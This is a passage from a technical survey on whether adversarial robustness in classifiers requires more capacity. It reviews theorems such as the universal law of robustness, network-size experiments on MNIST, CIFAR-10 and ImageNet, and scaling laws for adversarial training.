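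Capacity did seem to matter in an approximation to kernel classifiers that takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier on a fixed number of random features. Using more random features made these classifiers consistently more robust, except when they combined the Laplacian kernel with squared error. By contrast, in a theoretical study of random features that Yadav and colleagues cite, Hassani and Javanmard found that adding parameters can reduce robustness on new data when the number of examples, inputs and random features all grow together.

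## Theorems on how large a robust classifier must be

A theorem can separate the effect of capacity from the effect of training because it can cover every classifier of a given size, whatever method produced it. This is hard to do with experiments on SVMs and kernel classifiers.

### Separating boxes instead of points

Mądry and colleagues used a picture to explain why robustness might take more capacity than accuracy. In it, a straight line separates two classes of points. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can move each point anywhere within a square around it, so a robust boundary has to separate the squares of one class from those of the other. The straight line may cut through some squares even when no squares from different classes overlap.

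For example, suppose there are positive points at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a negative point at (2, 0.5). A horizontal line at height 0.25 separates them. With an epsilon of 0.5, each point becomes a square with sides of length 1. Neighbouring squares are one unit apart, but no straight line separates the classes, because part of the negative square lies directly between the two positive ones. A robust classifier can label a point negative when its horizontal position is within 1 of the value 2, and positive otherwise. A network can compute this rule with two hidden ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, so robustness takes only slightly more capacity here.

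Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a network, unlike a linear model, can keep its output constant around each training point. They relied on the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

The contrast with linear models is too strong, because robustness requires a constant label around each point, not a constant score. If one class is at −1 and the other at +1, the score $g(x) = x$ varies around both points, but any change smaller than 1 leaves its sign the same. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) also rejects the argument and describes classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples. It attributes strong adversarial examples in linear classifiers to overfitting, which tilts the boundary until it lies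 close to the data. Consistent with this, Bhagoji and colleagues made a linear SVM on MNIST more robust by removing directions in which the images vary little.

### A task that defeats every linear classifier

On some data, however, no linear classifier is robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of $d$ features independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5.

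Adding up the features gives an accurate linear classifier. With 40,000 features, the sum multiplied by $y$ has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong for about 3 inputs in 100,000. Random noise of up to 0.5 in every feature mostly cancels out and raises the error only to about 6 in 100,000. But an attacker can move every feature by 0.5 in the same direction, which shifts the sum by 20,000 and makes the classifier wrong almost every time.

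Every linear classifier gets at least 11% of attacked inputs wrong, whatever its weights. For any weights $w$, the mean margin is at most $0.02\|w\|_1$, while the attack lowers the margin by $0.5\|w\|_1$. The classifier is right under attack only if the margin exceeds its mean by more than $0.48\|w\|_1$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, the probability of this is at most $e^{-0.48^2/2}$, or 89%.

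A classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. A majority vote of three features is right 51.5% of the time without an attack, but only 13% of the time under attack, because all three features must then be right. Nakkiran proved that such a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack holds for all linear classifiers whose weights are 0 or 1.

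A slightly more complicated classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each feature to −1 or +1 before adding. A change of 0.5 never moves a feature past zero, so rounding undoes the attack, and the error under attack stays at 3 in 100,000. Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off that applies to every classifier on their data, whereas the trade-off in this task arises only because the classifier is restricted to being linear.

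Nakkiran acknowledged that rounding is a small addition and works only because the features are binary. Another example, which requires much more capacity, has as its input a string of random bits $z$ and one extra feature equal to $\epsilon g(z)$. The label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that no fast program can predict noticeably better than guessing. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra feature without error. An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from the bits, which takes time exponential in their number. The example proves that robustness can require exponentially more capacity than accuracy, but it does not prove this for photographs, and Nakkiran noted that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature.

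### A threshold in place of more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied similar binary features, but their classifier must use training examples to learn which sign of each feature goes with which class. Each feature has the sign typical of the example's class with probability $1/2 + \tau$.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, $\tau$ is 0.08, and the learner sees a single example. It can use that example as its weights, reversing the signs if the label is −1. These weights match the true pattern on about 5,800 features. On new inputs, the margin has a mean of 256 and a standard deviation of about 100, so clean accuracy is about 99.5%. An L-infinity attack with epsilon 0.05 lowers the margin by 500, which reduces accuracy to below 1%.

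Weights that matched the true pattern on every feature would have a mean margin of 1,600 and would easily withstand this attack. To be robust, a linear classifier therefore needs more examples, so that it can learn the pattern more precisely. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when one example is just enough for good clean accuracy, a robust linear classifier can need a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. If epsilon exceeds $3\tau$, no amount of data is enough.

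A classifier that first sets each feature to −1 or +1 according to its sign needs no extra data. In this example, the weights from the single training point give 99.5% accuracy under any attack with an epsilon below 1. This result depends on the features being binary. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with normally distributed features, every learning method, linear or not, needs more data.

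They tested the idea by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds. The network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to binary, thresholds made no significant difference. The original MNIST network could have learned the same thresholds, so fixing them reduced its capacity while improving its robustness, which shows that the right kind of nonlinearity can matter more than size.

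### The universal law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved a lower limit on size that applies to almost any kind of model. It measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the output can change per unit of L2 distance. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness because an attacker has to move the input by at least $1/L$ to bring a classifier's score from 1 to zero.

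Suppose a model $f$ with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise in the labels, meaning the part of their variation that the inputs cannot explain. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \Delta$, then with high probability

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are usually enough to fit $n$ points. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the data, takes about $nd$. With a hundredth of that number, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is ten times as high.

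The law rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Without noise, a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly.
- A small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the function, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

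The proof is simplest for labels that are +1 or −1 at random. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so it takes at least one of these values with probability only about $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit $n$ labels, the function must take the rare value on many inputs, which happens with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of models with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection of $e^p$ functions. The probability that any of them fits the data is then at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

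The limit is nearly the best possible, because a model can store all $n$ training points and their labels in $n(d+1)$ numbers and output a smooth bump of the right sign around each point.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 0.9 million to 9 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy had already jumped to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters. That is somewhat below this range, but above the 60,000 predicted by a rule of one parameter per training image.

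Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison "highly speculative". The noise level of MNIST is a guess, and the experiments used L-infinity attacks instead of L2. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

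The law concerns how smoothly a model fits its training data, whereas the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images. A large model can fit the training data smoothly and still misclassify new images. The limit can also be avoided with a small model if it does not fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke pointed out that early stopping, already used against robust overfitting, can achieve this. The Lipschitz constant measures the model's steepest slope over all inputs, which may occur far from any realistic input.

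### Extensions of the law

The factor of $d$ depends on the distribution of the data. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. This bound rules out smooth models with far fewer than $n$ parameters, but not those with between $n$ and $nd$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the stronger bound for some distributions that do not satisfy isoperimetry, but requires an extra condition on the model's capacity.

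The parameter count does not fully measure capacity either. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with weights of unlimited size that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey it even with such weights, up to a logarithmic factor. The original law concerns models that predict numbers, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it to classifiers. A classifier needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to both fit its training data and make stable, confident predictions.

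More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, tried to connect the law to robustness on new inputs, which Bubeck and Sellke had called a "fantastic open problem". If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and clean training error $E$, an L2 perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ can raise its training error to at most $(\sqrt{E} + L\epsilon)^2$. Its expected error on new inputs is at least the noise variance $\sigma^2$, since no function can predict the noise. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $E = 0.09$ and $L\epsilon = 0.1$, the robust training error is at most 0.16, so the robust error on new inputs is higher by at least 0.09. A smooth function that fits noise therefore appears more robust on the training data than it is on new inputs. However, More and colleagues considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, whatever their number of parameters, so their result gives no minimum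 size for a robust network.

### Exponential size for robustness on new inputs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a classifier can need far more parameters to be robust on new inputs than on its training data. About $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify $n$ well-separated training points robustly. But high robust accuracy on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$, even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

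Their proof uses a grid in which each of $d - 1$ features takes one of $K$ evenly spaced values and each grid point receives an arbitrary label. The last feature is slightly above 1/2 for positive points and slightly below for negative ones, so a linear classifier can use it to classify every point correctly. A tiny attack can set this feature to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier must learn each grid point's label from the other features. With $d = 21$ and $K = 5$, there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, labels to learn.

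A network with $p$ parameters can reproduce arbitrary labels on only a limited number of points, called its VC dimension, which grows no faster than a power of $p$. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, so $p$ must too. This holds even if the network is allowed to misclassify a small fraction of the points.

Li and colleagues conjectured that networks lose robust accuracy on new data because of limited expressive power rather than flaws in the training algorithms. In the same paper they proved that classifying arbitrary well-separated classes can take exponentially many parameters even without an attacker. But ordinary networks classify photographs accurately, so photographs must have structure that worst cases such as arbitrary labels on a grid lack.

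One possible structure is that the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, in which case the required size grows roughly exponentially with $k$ instead of $d$. For MNIST, $k$ may be about ten. This result assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, which would mean turning one plausible digit into another. FGSM and PGD are not restricted to the surface and can produce patterns that never occur in handwriting.

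### Real image classes are well separated

Two years earlier, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring real data. They found the L-infinity distance from each training image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each data set, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the ImageNet categories.

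| Data set | Usual test epsilon | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Test images were also far from training images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, altered versions of two training images with different labels could coincide only if epsilon were at least 0.106, or about 27/255, compared with the usual budget of 8/255.

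Yang and colleagues proved that this kind of separation guarantees a perfectly robust and accurate classifier. Suppose inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to each complete class and chooses the nearest. An attack smaller than $r$ leaves the input within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the prediction does not change. They concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these data sets, and attributed the observed trade-off to current training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods.

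This classifier, however, needs the complete classes, including every image that could occur. If it has only a sample, a new picture of a cat may be closer in pixel values to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. The separation result also doesn't limit the classifier's size. The classes on Li and colleagues' grid are well separated too, so a perfect classifier exists there, but it is exponentially large. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) adds that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data, even when an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn.

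### Width, depth and the size of the attack

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) gives more detailed answers for the easier problem of fitting a training set robustly. It expresses the size of the attack as a ratio $r$, the L2 budget divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. At $r = 1$, the regions around the closest two such points touch and robust classification becomes impossible.

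If $r$ is below $1/(5n\sqrt{d})$, a robust fit takes no more parameters than an ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors. For a data set the size of MNIST, this threshold is about one in 8 million, which is far too small to matter in practice. At larger ratios, some data sets require at least $r^2 \min(n-1, d)$ units in the first hidden layer. With $r = 0.5$ and MNIST's dimensions, this minimum is 196 units and about 154,000 parameters.

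Kim and colleagues also proved that about $nd^2r^4$ parameters are always enough at such ratios. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 2.3 billion for the same example. The hardest data set could require any number between the two figures.

A deep network can be much narrower than expected from these numbers. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proves that width needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$ to maintain a fixed level of robustness. The paper's network first projects the data into a few dimensions while keeping the regions around different points apart. But its depth grows in proportion to $n$, so it is unlike any network in use.

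Egosi and colleagues show that a network of fixed width cannot maintain the same robustness as the data set grows. At a width of 12, which is enough to fit the data when robustness is not required, their upper limit on the guaranteed attack radius halves each time the number of points grows 64-fold. This may help explain why wider networks tend to be more robust, but they studied only what a network can represent, not what training finds.

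### A capacity bound for in-context learning

Language models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) analysed how capacity affects the robustness of in-context learning in a model with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to relate parts of a text to each other. Each task is a linear regression with its own weights, drawn from a normal distribution. The attacker shifts this distribution by up to a distance $\rho$, which changes the tasks the model is given, not the individual inputs.

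After the shift, the model's expected error is at most

$$R_0 + C_1\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $R_0$ is the error without a shift, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The capacity $m$ is the dimension of each attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel. While the term containing $m$ dominates, a model with four times the head dimension can tolerate twice the shift. The next term does not depend on $m$, so the guaranteed tolerance eventually stops growing with capacity.

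Zhang and colleagues checked the main derivations with the proof assistant Lean. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity changes with head dimension, so the theorem does not explain why capacity helps. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error of large models, so it does not show that small ones must fail. Bubeck and Sellke's law does rule out small models, but it does not show that large ones succeed.

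In simulations with head dimensions from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models by reversing the labels of some examples in the prompt and finding the largest fraction at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this fraction was 44%, 51% and 59% for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A model that learned only from the prompt should fail once most labels are wrong, so the fractions above 50% suggest that the larger models partly relied on what they already knew about the task, which the theorem does not cover.

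### From theorems to trained networks

A lower limit on size also applies to trained networks, because training cannot find a classifier that does not exist. Nakkiran, Li and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues proved that certain data sets require large or complicated classifiers, but none of them showed that photographs or malware form data sets of this kind. The universal law applies to data that is much more typical, but only for models that fit noise in the labels.

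Constructions of robust networks prove that a large enough network can be robust, but gradient descent may not find the robust solution. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that ordinary training favours simple, easy-to-fit features over complex robust ones. A network with ample capacity can therefore remain fragile unless the training method directs that capacity towards robustness.

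According to the theorems, adversarial training of a linear SVM can succeed or fail, depending on the data. No training method can make a linear classifier robust to the L-infinity attack on Nakkiran's binary data, but adversarial training can do so on the data that Tsipras and colleagues analysed. MNIST under L2 attacks is closer to the second case, because a much more robust linear classifier, the projected SVM, exists for the same images.

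## Experiments that vary the size of the network

Researchers have trained the same network design at several sizes and attacked each version to test whether adversarial training makes larger networks more robust. The results need careful interpretation because larger networks usually classify clean images better too.

### Early experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues widened their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and found that the extra size improved accuracy on clean test images only in combination with adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the wider network overfitted slightly and misclassified 1.14% of clean images, compared with 0.94% for the narrower one. With it, the wider network's error on clean images averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 0.84% for the narrower one. The 17.9% error rate on FGSM examples is for the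 wider network only, so the experiment is weak evidence about how size affects robustness, even apart from the change in the stopping rule.

Kurakin and colleagues ran a more controlled test on ImageNet in 2016. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and changed nothing else in the design. The number of weights in a convolution depends on the number of filters in both its own layer and the previous one, so doubling the filters everywhere roughly quadruples the parameters. The largest network therefore had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. For each factor, they trained one network normally and another partly on one-step adversarial examples.

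Clean accuracy rose with network size, so robustness was measured as the ratio of accuracy on adversarial images to accuracy on clean ones. With ordinary training, the ratio peaked at an intermediate size. With adversarial training, it rose steadily over the whole range, and it approached 1 for one-step attacks when the network had twice the usual number of filters. Under iterative attacks, it also rose with size, with some exceptions, but never came close to 1.

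The steady rise under one-step attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. One-step training barely protected the standard network against a strong iterative attack, and a larger network may just have a more misleading gradient. The trend under iterative attacks is better evidence, but all the networks compared were fragile.

Kurakin and colleagues also made the network deeper by adding two Inception blocks. The table gives accuracy under the one-step attack they used in training.

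| Network | Training | Clean images | Test epsilon 4/255 | Test epsilon 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard depth | Ordinary | 78.4% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Deeper | Ordinary | 78.7% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Standard depth | Adversarial | 77.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Deeper | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.7% | 74.4% |

They concluded that the deeper network benefits more from adversarial training. It kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack than the standard network, but it was also more robust after ordinary training. At 4/255, adversarial training raised the standard network's accuracy by 46.8 percentage points and the deeper one's by 45.7. Depth therefore helped a little with either kind of training, and these figures do not show that adversarial training in particular needs a deeper network.

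### Networks too small for PGD training

The clearest evidence for the capacity claim comes from the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Their smallest network had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each network with PGD at an epsilon of 0.3. After four doublings, the network had 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, the same sizes as in their best MNIST network.

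Even a small network learned to classify digits accurately with ordinary training, but the small networks trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image. No attack can change a constant answer, though it is right for only about one digit in ten. Mądry and colleagues reasoned that a small network has to give up performance on clean images to gain any robustness.

The layer sizes roughly indicate where this failure ends. Most of the parameters connect the second convolutional layer to the hidden units. Two pooling steps reduce the image from 28 by 28 to 7 by 7, so if the convolutions preserve its size, the smallest network has 4 × 7 × 7 × 64 = 12,544 such connections. Each doubling quadruples that number, so two doublings bring it to about 200,000. Bubeck and Sellke noted that robust accuracy had jumped to about 90% at that size.

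The smallest of these networks may have failed even though it can represent a robust classifier. It has more parameters than a linear SVM for the same ten digits. Something like the rounding defence for MNIST needs very few filters, and the best network ended up using only three in its first layer. PGD training may be unable to find a small robust network from a random start, in which case the extra parameters matter more to the search than to the final classifier.

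On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network (ResNet) with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. A ResNet has shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past that block. The wide version classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20-step PGD. On both data sets, larger networks reached a lower loss on the adversarial examples used in training. Because of robust overfitting, a lower training loss does not guarantee better robustness on test images.

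Larger networks were also harder to fool with transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that as the networks grew, the gradients of the network the attacker used became less like those of the target. An attack built on one large network is therefore less likely to work on another.

### Size without adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better after ordinary training, especially when epsilon was small. If size alone made networks robust, adversarial training might matter less than it appears to. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, tested the effect of size with a stronger set of attacks. They widened a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, without adversarial training, and counted how many of the images it classified correctly before the attacks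 were still classified correctly under attack.

Wider networks did better against FGSM and PGD but not against Carlini and Wagner's slower CW attack, which searches for a small L2 change without following the gradient of the network's training loss. Sun and colleagues found that this gradient shrank as the networks widened, which could weaken FGSM and PGD because they rely on it. They concluded that extra width brings no real robustness. The attacks also use different norms, so vanishing gradients may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a good reason to distrust gains that appear only under FGSM and PGD.

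In the same study, again with ordinary training, a small convolutional network was more robust than a linear SVM and logistic regression under every attack on three image data sets. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that the linear models were also less accurate on clean images, which affects the comparison even when it excludes images that a model misclassified before any attack.

A much larger study of ordinary networks found a strong benefit from size, but against attacks of another kind. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the attack, and fitted the formula

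$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 12.53\log_{10} N - 0.46\log_{10} D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. A model with ten times as many parameters had a success rate about 12.5 points lower. Ten times as much training data lowered it by only half a point. When Zimmerli and colleagues considered data alone, ten times as many images seemed to be worth 3.2 points, but larger models usually train on larger data sets, and most of that apparent benefit came from their size.

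The formula also leaves much unexplained. It predicts a success rate of about 20% for DINOv2-G, a model with 1.14 billion parameters, but the actual rate was 10.3%. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the strength of the DINOv2 models to carefully selected training images. The models in the study differ in design and training method as well as size, so the coefficient for $N$ may partly reflect the effects of those differences.

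The attacks included random changes to colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of objects. They had no perturbation budget and were not adapted to the model under test. The study therefore measures how well a model copes with a fixed collection of unusual images. An evasion attacker looks for a change that fools a particular model, and a model can do well on the collection while still being vulnerable to many such changes. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

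One of their side experiments shows how much further training can improve a network without changing its size. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters and was among the most vulnerable models, on additional images with geometric patterns. On a ten-category test with one such pattern, it then came about as close to human accuracy as DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters.

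### Depth, width and the placement of parameters

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) argued from ImageNet experiments that networks considered deep for ordinary image recognition are still shallow for adversarial training. It also found that robust training on large data sets depends on proper normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers.

Normalisation can make up for a network's smaller size. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) describes networks that adjust their normalisation to each input. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 categories, these networks were more robust than ordinary networks with more parameters.

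Adding parameters can also reduce robustness. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Hanxun Huang and others varied the depth and width of adversarially trained networks. They found that more parameters did not always help, and that reducing the capacity of a network's last stage sometimes made it more robust.

The last stage usually holds most of the parameters. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues has stages with 160, 320 and 640 filters. A layer in the last stage has 16 times as many weights as one in the first, so if all stages have the same number of layers, the last one holds about three quarters of the weights. In a typical ResNet, the image's height and width halve from one stage to the next. The network then applies each filter at a quarter as many positions, so every stage takes about the same amount of computation. Shifting width from the last stage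 to the first can therefore cut the parameter count sharply without reducing computation. Parameter count and computation are both common measures of capacity, and they can rank the same two networks differently.

### Growing and pruning networks

Ye and colleagues asked whether it also matters when a network receives its parameters. They used a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with eight blocks, and started each block at a quarter of its usual internal width. At regular intervals during PGD training, they widened one block by about 15%, so ten such steps would restore its usual width. The new filters initially contributed nothing to the block's output, so each step added weights for training to adjust but left the network's predictions essentially unchanged.

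To choose which block to widen, they recorded each block's output on a batch of adversarial examples and calculated how much it varied along each independent direction. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation, measured by singular values, that falls along direction $i$, and $d$ is the block's current width, its score is

$$u = \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)}{d}$$

The numerator is the effective number of directions along which the block's output varies. It equals 4 when the output varies equally along four directions, and 1 when it varies along only one. A high score means that the output varies along many directions relative to the block's width, and the method widens the block with the highest score.

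The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with training and test epsilons of 8/255. All five networks take about the same amount of computation to run. "Stabilised" means that the training loss included an extra term that favours weights around which the loss changes little.

| Training method | Parameters, relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
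| Growth by score | 74.8% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Fixed size, stabilised | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Growth in a fixed order, stabilised | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Growth by score, stabilised | 78.6% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

Most of the improvement that Ye and colleagues emphasise, from 51.70% to 56.94%, comes from stabilisation, which raised accuracy to 56.05% without growing the network. Growing the stabilised network in a fixed order until it had the standard design added about half a point, and growing it by score added 0.9 points. Differences this small could disappear under a stronger attack. Ye and colleagues tested one type of network on one data set and acknowledge that they still need to use AutoAttack.

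The final network had 21.4% fewer parameters than a ResNet-18 but needed almost the same computation. Relatively more of its width must therefore be in the early blocks, where filters have fewer weights but the network applies them at more positions. This is consistent with the finding that a smaller last stage can help.

Pruning shrinks a large network by removing weights or whole filters while trying to preserve robustness. Ye and colleagues cite several such methods, including Hydra (Sehwag and others, 2020). Robust training can have a similar effect without a separate pruning step. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) found that PGD training and a penalty on large weights left many of the 64 filters in the first layer of a small CIFAR-10 network unused.

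If a trained network can do without many of its filters, they may have been useful mainly during training. This would fit the collapse of the smallest MNIST networks, but it fits less well with the growth experiments, in which networks started small and trained successfully. Even at a quarter of its usual internal width, however, a ResNet-18 has far more parameters than the MNIST networks that collapsed.

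### A small network with weight decay

Galloway and colleagues disagreed with the advice to use larger networks for adversarial training. They called it an arms race that encourages poor performance against attacks outside the chosen threat model. They instead proposed weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, as an SVM does.

The experiments began with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. The classifier has 785 parameters, one weight per pixel and an offset. FGSM finds the worst perturbation within epsilon for a linear classifier, so the table gives true robust accuracies for an epsilon of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the ordinary classifier in 2014.

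| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 1% |
| L2 weight decay | 96% | 41% |
| Adversarial, at epsilon 0.25 | 96% | 71% |

Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a very small linear model under attack from 1% to 71%, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that the method needs high capacity. Galloway and colleagues still did not consider the trained model a good classifier, because an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by completely changing about 20 pixels. When they doubled the training epsilon to 0.5, training failed. With an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey, so greater capacity would not have helped.

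In their main experiment, they trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with both weight decay and PGD at an epsilon of 8/255. The network had 184,800 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. With the size held constant, weight decay mostly added 3 to 6 percentage points to the network's accuracy under PGD for test epsilons below 16/255.

The wide network remained more accurate against L-infinity attacks within the training epsilon. The small network overtook it only above 40/255, five times the training epsilon, and its accuracy had already fallen to about 15% by 16/255. When the researchers swapped 26% of pixel values at random, the small network classified 63.1% of images correctly and the wide network 31.7%. These swaps test resistance to heavy noise, since they are not aimed at either network. An attack that could choose up to 1% of the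 pixel values and change them succeeded almost equally often against the two networks, 26.9% of the time against the small one and 28.4% against the wide one.

A network with a few hundred thousand parameters can therefore gain some robustness on CIFAR-10, and may handle unfamiliar disturbances better than a much larger one. The results are consistent with the finding that larger networks do better against the attack used in training. However, they do not isolate the effect of size, because the two networks also differed in depth, normalisation and training schedule.

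### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The best CIFAR-10 results also don't isolate the effect of network size, since they come from larger networks that trained on more images with more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) separated these factors using 238 training runs. They trained eight WideResNets, a wide type of residual network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million generated images, and a network saw nearly all of its images only once, so additional training data consisted of new images rather than repeats.

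They also varied the quality of the images, mainly by changing how many steps a diffusion model took to produce each one. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a simple formula accurately predicted a network's loss on attacked test images:

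$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the loss due to limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, and worse images raise $E$. The main constants come from 40 runs, which trained each of the eight networks at five data-set sizes. The formula can therefore estimate the effect of size at a fixed amount of data, unlike comparisons between record-holding networks.

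Training computation is proportional to $N \times D$, so on a fixed budget a larger network sees fewer images. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero under this constraint gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}$$

At this point, a 1% increase in size would reduce the loss as much as a 1% increase in data. Above it, the designer would get a lower loss by training a smaller network on more images.

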